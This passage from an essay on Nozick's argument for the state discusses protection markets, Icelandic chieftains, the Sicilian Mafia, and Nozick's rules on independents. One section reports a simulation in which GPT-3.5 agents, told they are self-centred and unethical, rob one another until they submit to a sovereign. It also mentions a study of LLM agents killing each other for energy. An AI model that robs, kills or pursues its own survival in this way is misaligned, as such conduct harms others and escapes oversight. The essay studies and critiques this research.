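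In their game, a customer of one agency, Able, accuses a customer of another, Baker, of violating her rights. Each agency can either back down or challenge, which means using force if necessary. Each most wants to challenge while the other backs down, but would rather back down than fight. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). It ranks both agencies backing down as second-best, though the argument does not depend on that.

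| | Baker challenges | Baker backs down |
|---|---|---|
| **Able challenges** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **Able backs down** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

The game has two stable outcomes in which each agency makes a definite choice. In one Able backs down, and in the other Baker does. Both are peaceful, but if Able's customer really is the victim, only the second respects rights, because in the first she gets no redress. Nothing in the payoffs favours the just outcome, and when agencies meet repeatedly, each has a reason to fight early to establish the pattern that suits it. An agency that always backs down loses customers, so the market becomes concentrated in the firms that win. This is close to Nozick's story about customers, but Cowen and Sutter say that the libertarian outcome would then prevail "only by luck."

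An arbitrator can improve on this. Suppose he uses the evidence to decide which agency should press its claim and which should yield. The favoured agency gets 4 by pressing, and the other gets 2 by yielding instead of 1 by fighting, so neither gains by disobeying. If each wins half the cases, both average 3. But the agencies could also ignore him and return to a pattern in which one always yields. To get them to follow his rulings, the network needs procedures for choosing arbitrators, admitting members and expelling those who disobey, and it can also use these procedures for other purposes.

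Cowen and Sutter imagine a new agency called Young Guns. The network refuses to admit it and forbids members to arbitrate with it, so that Young Guns must either fight constantly or back down constantly. Caplan and Stringham's reasoning suggests that Able would break ranks to avoid the cost of fighting. Cowen and Sutter give several reasons why it might not:

- The network can expel Able, and membership is valuable.
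- The network can stop employing any arbitrator who takes cases from outsiders, which is easier to monitor than secret price cuts.
- Able would like Young Guns to back down anyway, and its own customers may leave for a firmer member if it yields.
- Other members may help Able in a fight.

In the previous section's illustration, staying outside the shared court costs each client of an agency with 5 percent of the market about $180 more a year. If Young Guns is that agency, shutting it out costs each of the network's clients only $9.50 more a year, for disputes with Young Guns. The total loss is the same on both sides, but the network spreads it over nineteen times as many people. If the rival had half the market, each client on either side would lose $95.

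Exclusion should work well against a small entrant and badly against another large network. Caplan similarly noted that Visa and Mastercard compete, and that a large group of members can sometimes leave a network together. In 1858, for example, many banks left the Suffolk system, a Boston clearing club whose rules they disliked, for a new rival. Cowen and Sutter's counterexample is the National Collegiate Athletic Association. American colleges founded it in the early 1900s to limit violence in football, and it later restricted what colleges could pay players, even though a rival association existed. Neither case involves firms that can use force against each other, but they show that a network can either lose members to a rival or impose restrictions despite one.

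The network might also threaten to expel a member to make it change its laws. In Cowen and Sutter's example, one agency lets its customers grow and use drugs, and the other agencies threaten to expel it unless it bans drugs as they do. Cowen and Sutter admit that full price-fixing would be harder, since every member gains by cheating. They call the last stage, in which a core of agencies begins to tax, more speculative.

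The network can refuse to arbitrate with Young Guns without violating anyone's rights, because no agency owes another its cooperation. But a policy of always standing firm also requires the network to defeat valid claims by Young Guns' customers, which violates their rights. An honest network could refuse to share its court and still pay whenever its own investigation found that the outsider was right. Young Guns' customers would then get more than they do in the model, and the barrier to entry would be lower, so Cowen and Sutter's mechanism is strongest when the network is unjust.

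Robin Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, agreed with Friedman that outlaw firms would probably lose customers even without much coordination against them, and with Caplan that network effects might be weak. But he was worried enough about collusion to propose private law under antitrust regulation. An antitrust regulator has to be able to overrule the agencies, so the proposal brings back the final authority that the anarchist wanted to avoid.

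### Protectors who prey on their customers

In the models so far, customers can leave their agencies. But people who are good at protecting others from violence are often good at violence themselves. Benson (1999), in *An Economic Theory of the Evolution of Governance*, argues that institutions may evolve to coordinate extortion as well as trade. Konrad and Skaperdas (2006), in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, model protectors competing for territory whose residents cannot move.

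The models begin without any protectors. Each person has one unit of effort and becomes either a peasant or a bandit. A peasant who spends a share *x* of his effort on guarding his crop produces 1 − *x* and keeps a fraction *p*(*x*) of it, so his income is *p*(*x*)(1 − *x*). Bandits take the rest. People change occupations until both give the same income. In the simplest example, *p*(*x*) = *x*, so a peasant does best by spending half his effort on guarding. He produces 1/2 and keeps half of it, for an income of 1/4. Half the population become bandits, so 1,000 people produce 250 units instead of the 1,000 they could have produced.

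Guarding together is more efficient than guarding alone. In the example, an average contribution of *z* gives every member of a group protection worth √*z*, so if everyone contributes 1/4, each receives protection worth 1/2. Villagers who contribute voluntarily give less than 1/4, because each supplies all the effort in his contribution but receives only a fraction of the benefit. In a village of *k* people, each contributes 1/(4*k*²) of his effort, which is 1/16 when there are two people and 1/400 when there are ten, so small villages do best.

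A ruler can solve this problem by hiring guards, along with praetorians, an elite corps that watches the guards and helps to collect tribute. But he takes whatever the peasants cannot keep from him. If they can resist him only as well as they resisted bandits, they still end up with 1/4, and he keeps the whole gain from better protection. If he is better than bandits at taking things, they end up with less than they had under anarchy. Konrad and Skaperdas think the second case is more likely, because a ruler is better organised than bandits.

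Other people then notice his profits and set up as lords. Each lord hires warriors, and his share of the peasants depends on how many warriors he has compared with the other lords. New lords enter as long as a lord earns more than a peasant. When entry stops, everyone earns roughly 1/4, so total output must be roughly 250 again, with warriors, guards and praetorians consuming what bandits used to take.

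The table applies the formulas to 1,000 people, not counting the single ruler. It assumes that the ruler needs 50 praetorians and that a village needs at least ten people. In the fourth row, a peasant who spends *x* on guarding keeps only *x*² from the ruler.

| Arrangement | Income of an ordinary person | Total output | Profit of the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | 0.25 | 250 | No ruler |
| Self-governing villages | 0.27 | 274 | No ruler |
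| One ruler, no better than bandits at taking | 0.25 | 380 | 130 |
| One ruler, better than bandits at taking | 0.15 | 285 | 137 |
| Competing lords after free entry | About 0.25 | About 250 | Almost nothing above an ordinary income |

Only a ruler without rivals gains much. Ordinary people are best off in self-governing villages, but these do not last when lords are nearby, because the villages have to support warriors too. Konrad and Skaperdas calculate that a village facing two lords must spend half its effort on defence, even if every villager contributes his full share. They found no case in which such a village survived, but they do not claim to have ruled one out.

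In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, the long-run result is several lords, each dominant on his own land. This supports part of Nozick's prediction, because it resembles the outcome in which agencies split the territory. It does not support his account of why customers end up with a particular agency. Nozick's customers move to the agency that protects them best, while the peasants in the model stay put and the lords fight over them. Konrad and Skaperdas think this kind of competition has been more common in history than competition for people who can leave. They also argue that a lord cannot credibly promise a low tribute, because nothing holds him to the promise once he has the power to take more.

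In Nozick's account, a moral constraint is supposed to keep a protector from extorting. Every lord in the model lives by extortion, so the model tests whether a monopoly of protection is likely among predators, not whether an agency that never extorts could permissibly acquire one.

### How decisive fighting is

Whether one protector wins outright depends partly on how much it gains from extra fighting effort. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, defines anarchy as a system in which people can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Each contestant divides his effort between producing and fighting. Hirshleifer concludes that anarchy can be stable only if fighting has strongly diminishing returns and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it may break down into a hierarchy or into a formless condition that he calls "amorphy."

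He measures the returns to fighting with a decisiveness parameter, usually written *m*. In a common version of the formula, if two sides put in fighting efforts *A* and *B*, the first side gets the share

*A*ᵐ / (*A*ᵐ + *B*ᵐ).

If *A* is twice *B*, the first side gets 59 percent when *m* is 0.5, 67 percent when *m* is 1, and 80 percent when *m* is 2. A low *m* suits places where strong walls and long distances leave a larger force with only a small advantage, while a high *m* suits open ground, where the larger force takes nearly everything.

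The effect builds up if the winner can use his gains in the next fight. If both sides always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, and one starts with twice as much as the other, then after three rounds the stronger side has 52 percent of the total if *m* is 0.5, 67 percent if *m* is 1, and 91 percent if *m* is 1.5. Its advantage fades when *m* is below 1 and grows when *m* is above 1, until the weaker side has almost nothing. This simplified example gives only the rough idea behind Hirshleifer's first condition, because in his model the contestants choose how hard to fight. The second condition matters because a contestant who cannot live on his share has to give up or submit, even if the balance of force is steady.

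Konrad and Skaperdas use the same parameter, *m*, but consider only values up to 1, which may partly explain why they find several lords rather than a single conqueror. Within that range, a higher *m* makes lords hire more warriors and lowers their profits, so fewer lords can make a living.

Decisiveness also helps distinguish Nozick's cases. When it is high, the same agency tends to win every battle and the others lose their clients, while agencies that fight to a draw because it is low have a reason to look for a judge. *Vote or fight* (2021), revised in 2024, models a related choice for whole countries, where voting can replace fighting over political power if the losing side accepts the result. Data on many countries over time support its prediction that the economic factors that influence fighting also influence voting. A court shared by rival agencies likewise depends on the losers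 accepting its rulings.

Hirshleifer's model also leaves out rights, since its contestants seize whatever they can profit from seizing. Agencies that respected rights would fight only over disputed verdicts. The winner would gain a ruling and perhaps some new customers, but not the loser's land, so each victory would add much less to its resources for the next fight. Among such agencies, most of the movement toward a single firm would have to come from customers choosing to switch.

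## Private protection in medieval Iceland, Sicily and simulated societies

Medieval Icelandic farmers had a legal right to change protectors, while Sicilian shopkeepers mostly dealt with whichever Mafia family controlled their district. Researchers have also simulated societies in which AI agents rob one another until they submit to a ruler. These cases help test the assumptions behind the economic models, especially that customers can leave and that protectors respect rights.

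### Iceland

Norse settlers began arriving in Iceland in about 870, and the island had no king until the Icelanders accepted Norwegian rule in 1262–64. Gogłoza's *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* (2018) describes how private people made, judged and enforced the law before then. The only public official, the Lawspeaker, had no executive power.

A free farmer and a chieftain, or *goði*, formed an alliance by declaring it publicly before witnesses, and either could end it in a similar way at a set time. The chieftain supported his followers in disputes and appointed judges to the courts. The courts had no officers to carry out their verdicts, so the winner of a case enforced the verdict himself or paid someone else to do it. The chieftaincy was private property that its owner could sell, give away or leave to an heir. A chieftain who attracted too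 few followers lost prestige and might have to sell.

David Friedman's *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979) made Iceland a standard example for defenders of private law. Friedman stressed that a victim's claim to compensation was property, so a man too weak to collect what a powerful neighbour owed him could sell the claim to someone stronger. Suppose a claim is worth 100 and the victim has no chance of collecting it. If a buyer has an 80 percent chance of collecting and would spend 20 on the attempt, the claim is worth 60 to him, and any price between 0 and 60 leaves both better off. This partly remedies Locke's problem of the person who has a valid claim but cannot enforce it, and the victim does not need to subscribe to an agency.

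Iceland is good evidence for Nozick's first step, in which people obtain protection by agreement. But Gogłoza argues that libertarian writers have exaggerated how many people had a choice. Early in the twelfth century, only 4,560 farmers had full rights, in a population of about 60,000. More people than that benefited, because each of these farmers headed a household, and his chieftain's protection was also useful to its other members. But the servants and labourers had to follow the chieftain their master chose.

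Farmers' choice of chieftain was also limited. A farmer needed special permission to choose a chieftain from outside his quarter, one of the four regions of the island. Tenants faced economic pressure to follow the chieftain who owned their farm. Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Orri Vésteinsson thinks that tenants held about 2,500 farms in the twelfth century and had little political freedom, while Jón Viðar Sigurðsson thinks that tenants made up at most a quarter of farmers even in the thirteenth century and were fairly independent.

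The law also violated the kind of rights that Locke and Nozick had in mind. Adults who neither owned nor rented land had to join a household. A court could outlaw those who were able to work and did not join one, and people could castrate or even kill them without legal liability. Icelanders kept captives as slaves until about the mid-eleventh century, and debt slavery lasted as long as the commonwealth did. So Iceland cannot serve as the history without rights violations that Nozick needs, although most of these wrongs did not come from competition between chieftains.

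That competition later weakened. According to *Viking Age Iceland* (2022), no chieftain gained control of a wide territory until the late twelfth century, or the early thirteenth in some regions. Then a small group of "big chieftains" emerged from the richest families, helped by wealth from controlling church property. By the thirteenth century a handful of families held most of the chieftaincies. By law a farmer could still change chieftains, but the right was of little use where one family owned every chieftaincy within his reach.

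From 1220 to 1262 the leading chieftains fought one another. Friedman blamed the collapse on the concentration of wealth and on the foreign idea of kingship, which led the chieftains to fight over who would rule the island rather than over who owed what to whom. He also estimated that the rate of killing in this period was roughly the American murder rate of his own time. That would make the breakdown less bloody than it sounds, but it does not show that the survivors were safe from plunder.

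Historians give other explanations:

- Durrenberger (1988) thinks the problem was a society with ranks but no state to uphold them. Chieftains needed imported luxury goods to keep their position. When they ceded their authority to the Norwegian king in 1262, the Icelanders asked for trading ships in return.
- Sverrir Jakobsson sees several causes, including the church's idea that authority covers a territory rather than a group of followers. When church offices and secular power separated, some families also gained at the expense of others.
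- Sigurðsson (2017), in *Friendship between Chieftains*, traces a slow concentration of power that began with the settlement. Friendships between chieftains shaped it throughout, and the Norwegian king became a player in Icelandic politics after 1220.

The historian Jesse Byock puts more emphasis on what limited the chieftains' power for so long. World History Encyclopedia's *Medieval Icelandic Government* quotes him describing Iceland as "a self-limiting pattern of state formation", in which farmers resisted the kind of central authority that was growing in Scandinavia.

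These explanations matter for Nozick's second step, in which customers move to a single agency. Icelandic farmers could leave one chieftain for another, yet many chieftaincies survived for two or three centuries. When power concentrated, church wealth, purchases of chieftaincies and war seem to have contributed more than farmers' choices of chieftain. Buying a chieftaincy violates nobody's rights if its followers remain free to leave, but the wars violated many people's rights.

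Nozick could reply that the chieftains shared courts and a legislative council from early on, and so already formed the federation he described as one of his three outcomes. This is plausible for most of the period. But the courts depended on the chieftains to enforce their verdicts, and could not restrain a few families strong enough to ignore them. No chieftain came to dominate the whole island, and a foreign king eventually established the monopoly, so Iceland is not evidence for or against Nozick's later steps.

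### The Sicilian Mafia

In *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), Gambetta treats the Mafia as an industry that produces, promotes and sells private protection. He thinks people wanted this protection because trust was scarce. In one example, a cattle breeder and a butcher each expect the other to cheat, so both pay a mafioso a percentage to guarantee the sale.

Sicily abolished feudalism in 1812 and in 1860 joined the new Italian state, which could not reliably protect property there. Bandiera summarises the view of Gambetta and the nineteenth-century investigator Leopoldo Franchetti that the first mafiosi sold landowners the protection against predators that the state did not supply. The division of large estates also increased the supply of protectors by breaking up the feudal lords' private armies. Lemon growers, who had high profits and many poor neighbours, were among the mafiosi's customers.

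So far this resembles Nozick's first step. But a guarantor earns money only while people like the breeder and the butcher distrust each other, so he has a reason to let people who have not paid him cheat and be cheated. Nozick's agencies also profit from people's fear of being unprotected, but Nozick assumes that they try in good faith not to add to the danger.

Each Mafia family claimed a territory, usually a village or a district of Palermo, and a shopkeeper normally dealt with the family in whose territory he traded. This looks like the outcome in which agencies divide the land among themselves, although Gambetta notes that the Mafia grudgingly shared the market with smaller groups. *From Wild West to the Godfather*, which models the market for enforcement, describes mafias as coalitions of enforcers that arise where the state is weak. As Nozick predicted, the competing protectors formed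 a shared court. In the late 1950s, the families of the province of Palermo set up a commission to settle disputes among themselves. In the early 1980s, the strongest faction, led by the family from Corleone, took control of the commission by killing hundreds of its rivals.

Gambetta distinguishes protection from extortion, in which the protector himself is the threat. The distinction is clear in principle, but a customer may have trouble applying it. Suppose 100 shops suffer 20 burglaries a year, each costing 500. The average loss is 100 per shop, so protection is worth up to 100 a year to each owner. If 80 shops buy protection and the burglars all turn to the other 20, each unprotected shop can expect one burglary a year, and protection becomes worth up to 500 to its owner. The protector has not threatened anyone. But if he had instead smashed the windows of every shop that refused to pay,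 at a cost of 500 a year to each, the unprotected owners would face the same loss.

On Nozick's account, if a protector makes his clients harder to rob and burglars turn to other shops, only the burglars violate those shopkeepers' rights, and the shopkeepers have no claim against the protector. But if the protector violates their rights himself, his monopoly rests on that violation. Bandiera uses the diversion of thieves to explain why the Mafia flourished where land had many owners, since each owner who bought protection pushed thieves toward his neighbours.

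The Sicilian Mafia sold guarantees and settled disputes for people who wanted them, but it also threatened people who refused to pay and used violence against its customers' competitors. The shopkeeper who refused to pay is the nearest Sicilian equivalent of Nozick's independent, but the Mafia attacked him to make him a customer, not to protect its clients from his methods. Sicily is evidence that protection tends toward local monopoly, and that the tendency is at least as strong when the monopolist is unjust. However, Sicily had a government throughout, though a weak one, so it was never a state of nature.

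### Artificial Leviathan

Unlike history, a simulation can be rerun with one condition changed. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024, since revised), Dai, Yang and colleagues simulated a small society of AI agents. OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 Turbo generated each agent's decisions. They wanted to see whether the agents would follow the path Hobbes described, from a war of all against all to submission under an absolute sovereign.

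In the standard set-up, nine agents each start with ten units of land and two of food, and each eats one unit of food a day. Every day an agent may farm, rob, trade or donate. Farming yields the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. The agents have numerical traits such as aggressiveness and strength, and each remembers the last 30 events it took part in.

An agent that is robbed can resist or concede. If it resists, its chance of winning depends on the difference in strength. If it concedes, it becomes the robber's permanent subordinate. The superior should protect the subordinate from outsiders but may take any amount of its land and food, and the subordinate may not resist. If the superior later concedes to another agent, all its subordinates pass to the new superior. Dai and colleagues call each such submission a social contract, and they say that a commonwealth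 exists once everyone is under a single agent.

All four standard runs ended this way, on day 21 in the run described in detail. The paper also reports many variations, for a total of 85 runs, and compares the agents' behaviour before and after a sovereign emerged.

| Share of all actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery attempts | 0.391 | 0.037 |
| Robbery attempts that the victim resisted | 0.312 | 0.010 |
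| Farming | 0.477 | 0.737 |
| Offers to trade | 0.132 | 0.228 |
| Trades that the other agent accepted | 0.044 | 0.068 |

The robbery rate fell by about 90 percent. Trade grew, but the agents did not become more willing to accept offers. They accepted about a third before and 30 percent after.

Dai and colleagues do not report what share of all their runs produced a sovereign, and some conditions delayed or prevented one. When agents remembered only one day, they took more than 90 days on average to submit to a sovereign, and sometimes no commonwealth formed. When the researchers restricted the model to its most likely responses, the agents only robbed and resisted. Changing the number of agents to 5 or 15 made little difference, and most changes to their traits also had little effect.

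The rules of the simulation explain much of this result. Nobody can withdraw a concession, and each one joins two groups, so nine independent agents end up under one ruler after exactly eight concessions. As long as independent agents sometimes concede, a single sovereign will eventually emerge. In Nozick's account, by contrast, a client who dislikes his agency can leave it.

The instructions to the agents had a similar effect. Dai and colleagues told them that they were self-centred and free of ethical restraints, and that an agent short of food should rob. They also told victims to resist at first and to concede only after losing many times to the same robber. Once an agent had subordinates, it was told that robbing them would bring no fame. The agents did not need to rob to survive, because ten units of land yield five units of food a day on average, five times what an agent eats. The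 strongest agent did not have much of an advantage either. Strengths have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and an agent stronger than its opponent by 0.2 wins only 55 percent of the time. Luck in the early fights probably had a large effect on who ruled.

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey of research on AI agents, cites the simulation as a sign that such agents can establish institutions spontaneously. That seems too strong, because Dai and colleagues wrote the institution into the rules and told the agents when to accept it. In places they are more careful than the survey, describing their result as a pattern that can arise from the drives and constraints they supplied, and they do not claim to have modelled any real society.

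The process is also Hobbes's rather than Nozick's. Hobbes thought that a promise of obedience made to a conqueror out of fear was binding. Locke denied this in the *Second Treatise* (sect. 176), arguing that a robber who forces me at knifepoint to sign over my estate gains no title to it. The agents submit in much the same circumstances, since every contract in the simulation begins with a robbery. The simulation therefore cannot be an example of Nozick's first two steps, even though it ends with one protector for everyone. It cannot test the later steps, because no independents remain.

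Other researchers have since run related simulations, but nobody appears to have replicated this one with a newer model. *MASS* (2026) simulated agents who reallocate resources through conflict and cooperation without a state. The agents put about 23 percent of social resources into conflict under anarchy and less than 10 percent once a government had emerged. *MASS* presents this as support for the theory that conflict is necessary for state formation, but showing that would require simulating societies without conflict and finding that no state appeared.

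*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) says that existing simulations focus on short-term coordination and exchanges between pairs of agents, and neglect how authority develops over long periods. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) argues that LLM agents cannot yet stand in for people.

A simulation closer to Nozick's argument would let agents hire and leave protectors, forbid protectors to rob anyone, and avoid telling agents how to behave. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) partly meets the last condition, since its agents can share energy or kill one another for it but receive no instruction to survive. If one protector still came to serve almost everyone in a simulation that met all three conditions, the result would support Nozick's second step in a way that neither Iceland nor Sicily can.

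## The right to forbid others to enforce their own rights

Suppose customers gather in one agency, as Nozick predicts, and a few independents remain. On Locke's account, each independent may punish a client of the agency who has robbed him. In his third step, Nozick has to show that the agency may stop an independent from doing this, and that it needs only the rights its clients already had as individuals.

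In a 1969 open letter to the novelist Ayn Rand, who defended a minimal state, Childs turned the anarchist's complaint about monopoly into a dilemma. As Warren recounts it, if a state closes a citizen's private protective service by force, it attacks someone who has attacked nobody, but if it leaves the service alone, it gives up its monopoly. Nozick avoids the dilemma by arguing that some people endanger others by the way they enforce their rights, so stopping them is a form of defence.

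Nozick first considers milder measures (pp. 54–55). The agency could keep independents off its clients' land, but an independent might have weapons that reach across the boundary, or a helicopter that takes him straight to the wrongdoer. The agency could also let him punish whomever he thinks guilty and check afterwards whether he was right, but by then he may have killed an innocent client. So Nozick asks whether the agency may step in beforehand, when it knows only that the independent might be mistaken.

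### Why forbid an act instead of charging for it

Nozick approaches this through a more general question, which is when people may forbid an act and when they may only demand compensation for it. In his usage, a system forbids an act if it penalises whoever does it on top of making him compensate his victims (p. 57). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this in legal terms as a choice between a property rule, under which nobody may cross a right without its holder's consent, and a liability rule, under which anyone may cross it if he pays compensation. Since full compensation leaves a victim no worse off than he would have been without the act, it is not obvious why anyone would insist on a property rule.

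One problem is that wrongdoers often escape. Nozick treats the wrongdoer's choice as a gamble (pp. 59–61). With probability *p* he gets caught, and then he pays compensation *C*, suffers the distress *D* of arrest and trial, and pays the cost *E* of catching and trying him. Otherwise he keeps his gain *G*. These alone will probably not deter him if *p* × (*C* + *D* + *E*) is less than (1 − *p*) × *G*. Suppose a thief stands to gain $1,000 and has a one in five chance of being caught, and *C*, *D* and *E* add up to $1,500. His expected cost is $300 and his expected gain is $800, so theft pays. A further penalty of $2,500 would make the two equal.

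A liability rule also determines who gains from an exchange (pp. 63–65). Suppose a neighbour would pay up to $900 to dump rubble on my field, and $300 would leave me just as well off as before. If he may dump it without asking as long as he pays full compensation, I get $300 and he keeps the gain of $600. If he has to ask first, we might agree on $600, which splits the gain equally. Nozick sees no reason why the gains should always go to the person who crosses the boundary.

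Some injuries, such as death, may be impossible to compensate. A rule that allowed killing only with full compensation would then in effect forbid it, since nobody could meet the condition.

Nozick finds the argument from fear the most interesting (pp. 65–71). A man who hears that someone's arm was broken and that the victim collected $2,000 may think the victim lucky. If a stranger tells the same man, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I will pay you $2,000," the man will spend the month jumping at noises. Under a system that allowed assault as long as the attacker compensated the victim, many people would live in fear without ever being attacked, and nobody would compensate them, because no particular attacker caused their fear. The prospect of losing a car for a while, with full compensation, does not frighten people in this way. So Nozick thinks a society has a reason to forbid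 assault that does not apply to every boundary crossing.

The argument depends on facts about what people fear. Nozick concedes that if people who grew up among frequent attacks came to tolerate them, fear would not be a very deep explanation of why people forbid assault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he seems simply to assume that the agency's own measures against independents cause no comparable fear. An independent who expects armed men to arrive whenever he enforces a claim might well be afraid of them.

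Barnett (1977), in *Whither anarchy?*, rejects the whole inquiry. In a passage that Rothbard quotes in Mises Daily, he writes that "all violations of rights should be prohibited. That's what right means." Warren similarly objects that Nozick relies on a restricted conception of rights, while the anarchists he is answering hold a stronger one. Nozick would reply that a ban on every boundary crossing without prior consent is also hard to accept (pp. 71–73). Sometimes the person affected cannot be found or identified in advance, and the act may do a great deal of good. Such a ban would also punish people for accidents. This reply is fair for accidents and emergencies, but the agency knows who an independent is and can negotiate with him, so Nozick still has to explain why it need not ask for his consent.

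### Acts that only might do harm

An independent with a poor method of finding out who is guilty will still punish the right man some of the time. The agency therefore wants to forbid a risk of wrongful punishment, and Nozick admits that risk is a serious problem for anyone who believes in natural rights (pp. 74–75). In Locke's tradition, stealing even a penny violates a right. This makes it hard to set a limit on expected harm, meaning the chance of harm multiplied by its size, at which a risky act violates rights. A 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $100 of damage has an expected harm of one penny. With a limit of a penny, a great many ordinary activities would violate rights, but with a higher limit, stealing a penny would not.

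Nozick lists three ways to treat a risky act in a state of nature (pp. 75–76):

- People may forbid it and punish anyone who does it, even if no harm results.
- People may allow it if whoever does it compensates those he actually harms.
- People may allow it if whoever does it compensates everyone he puts at risk.

Paying everyone at risk is the fairest of these, but calculating and making the payments would be enormously expensive. Paying only those harmed is cheaper, but it does little for a victim who dies. The legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks, because each needs to impose some himself. Nozick replies that a child who dies from such a risk never gets the benefit of imposing risks in return (pp. 76–77).

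He does not settle which treatment suits which risk. Running trains may endanger a passer-by as much as forcing him to play Russian roulette with a great many empty chambers. A society might allow the trains because they are valuable, but a state of nature has no institution with the right to make that decision (p. 74).

The same difficulty arises with independents as a group. Each might punish too rarely to frighten anyone, while together they make life dangerous. Nozick says that no agency would then have the right to choose which of them may continue, because its powers are only the sum of the rights its clients have given it (p. 89). He considers the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's principle that people who restrain themselves in a fair cooperative scheme may demand the same restraint from others who benefit. The principle would let a group bind outsiders, but Nozick rejects it because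 he thinks it would not remove the need for the outsiders' consent (pp. 90–95).

Nozick therefore needs a right that one person could use against one independent, even one who decides guilt by reading tea leaves and does so only once every ten years (pp. 88–89). He bases this right on self-defence.

### Resisting a method that nobody has shown to be reliable

Nozick says that procedural rights have a very unclear status in a state of nature (p. 96). He denies that a person may forbid any method slightly riskier than his favourite, since somebody else could forbid his method on the same grounds. People must tolerate methods "in the 'neighborhood' of their own", but they may forbid far riskier ones (p. 98).

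He also denies that people may punish others for using a method they have not approved. If they could, a criminal could refuse to approve any method and legitimately punish everyone who tried to punish him. An agency cannot acquire such a right by combining clients who lack it (pp. 101–102).

According to Nozick, each person has a right to be shown that the method others are about to use on him is reliable and fair. Until someone makes that information available, he may resist. Once he has it, he must examine it conscientiously. If he finds the method acceptable, he may not punish people for using it, though he may still resist a particular verdict on the ground that he is innocent. If he finds the method unreliable or unfair, he may resist it. He may also authorise an agency to do all this for him (p. 102).

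A guilty client poses a difficulty, because if he has no right to resist, he cannot transfer one to his agency. Nozick asks what such a client would be defending himself against, and suggests "Too high a probability of a punishment he deserves?" (p. 103).

Nozick's answer depends on whether the punishment has happened yet. Before the punishment, the agency does not know whether its client is guilty. It may stop the independent from punishing the client while it investigates, but if it finds the client guilty, it must let the punishment go ahead. It would normally owe the independent compensation for the delay, which it could recover from a client who had falsely claimed to be innocent (p. 104).

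Nozick wants the agency to be able to punish the independent for having punished its client, even if the client was guilty. He relies on a principle about knowledge (pp. 106–107). Someone who knows that an act would violate a person's rights unless some condition holds may not do it until he has established, from the best feasible position for finding out, that the condition holds. Punishing a person violates his rights unless he is guilty, so an independent who has not properly established guilt may not punish. Anyone who has properly established that the independent broke this rule may punish him. Nozick compares the independent with a man who takes an object from a thief without knowing it was stolen. The thief has no complaint, but the taker still acted wrongly.

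Nozick applies these penalties only to independents who impose punishments of a kind that people fear. The agency will not punish an independent who uses a poor method but only takes money that he thinks a client owes him. If the client owed nothing, the independent has to compensate him in full (p. 105).

### Whether a wrong act is one that others may forbid

Mack argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Nozick's principle about knowledge does not give the agency a right to punish. Even if punishing a guilty man on poor evidence is morally defective, it does not follow that others may use force to prevent it. A man who never thanks the friend who saved his life acts badly, for example, but nobody may punish him for it. To conclude that others may forbid punishment on poor evidence, Nozick has to assume that such punishment violates a right or something equivalent to one, which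 is what he was trying to show.

Nozick uses Russian roulette as a comparison (p. 105). Someone who aims a revolver at another person and pulls the trigger imposes a risk even if the chamber is empty. The person facing the revolver has a right not to be shot, but on Locke's view a guilty man has lost his right not to be punished in proportion to his crime. The comparison therefore works for innocent clients but does not answer Mack's objection about guilty ones.

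A better reply is that Nozick can give up the claim about punishing independents and keep the claim about stopping them. Suppose independents accuse 100 clients, of whom 80 are guilty and 20 are innocent. Their method convicts all 80 guilty clients and 4 of the innocent ones. Those 4 have a right to resist and have authorised the agency to resist for them. The agency cannot yet tell which 4 are innocent, so it stops all 84 punishments and investigates. If it judges every case correctly, it only delays the independents' 80 valid claims.

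This gives the agency the final say over force against its clients without penalizing those who punish the guilty. But if its more cautious method fails to convict a quarter of the guilty clients, the independents permanently lose 20 valid claims. Roark (2007), in *Nozick’s Failed Defense of the Just State*, similarly objects that the steps leading to the state conflict with people's rights to defend themselves and to exact just restitution. Nozick can say that an independent who cannot show his claim to be valid has no right to act on it yet. But an independent who saw the crime himself may know that his claim is valid, and the agency may still stop him.

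### How a right that everyone has becomes a monopoly

The agency claims no special right here. It accepts that everyone, including the independents, may resist unreliable methods and stop others from using them. But it has the strength to act on its own judgment. It will publish a list of the methods it considers fair and reliable, and Nozick remarks that it would take "a brave soul" to use a method not yet on the list (p. 103).

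An independent may honestly believe that the agency's courts are unreliable, and if he is right he may resist them. The agency believes that its courts are reliable and generally known to be so, so it will punish him for resisting. Both sides apply the same principle, but the stronger side can enforce its judgment. Nozick calls this a de facto monopoly, because it rests on no exclusive right (pp. 108–109). The right to resist unreliable courts includes a right to stop others from using it wrongly, and only an agency much stronger than anyone else can use it against everybody. Nozick writes of the dominant agency, "Its power makes it the arbiter of correctness" (p. 118). He denies that this means might makes right, but he accepts that might determines which prohibitions people actually have to obey.

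The monopoly does not cover disputes among independents. Rothbard seems to overlook this when he asks by what right the agency outlaws peaceful arbitration between people who are not its clients. Nozick had already said that the agency has no business interfering if both independents are satisfied with their method (pp. 109–110). The exception is small. If 95 percent of people are clients and disputes arise at random, only one dispute in 400 is between two independents.

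Nozick counts this looser monopoly as a state's by weakening Weber's condition, requiring only that the agency be the sole effective judge of whether violence is permissible (pp. 117–118). This seems reasonable if the question is who decides in practice, since the agency decides in nearly every dispute. The weaker condition will not satisfy someone who thinks a state must also claim an authority that other people lack.

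Childs and Rothbard also object that the agency bans independents by a conscious decision, so no invisible hand is at work. The ban is a conscious decision, but an invisible-hand explanation requires only that the agency not aim to become a state, and it can decide to protect its clients from bad methods without having that aim.

### Who sets the limit

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an independent's method convicts 20 percent of the innocent people he accuses, the agency's method convicts 5 percent, and the agency bans any method that convicts more than 10 percent. The independent must stop using his method, while the agency may keep using its own. This result depends on the limit the agency chose, and other people could choose different limits.

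| Who sets the limit | Highest error rate allowed | Independent's method (20%) | Agency's method (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency | 10% | Banned | Allowed |
| The independent | 25% | Allowed | Allowed |
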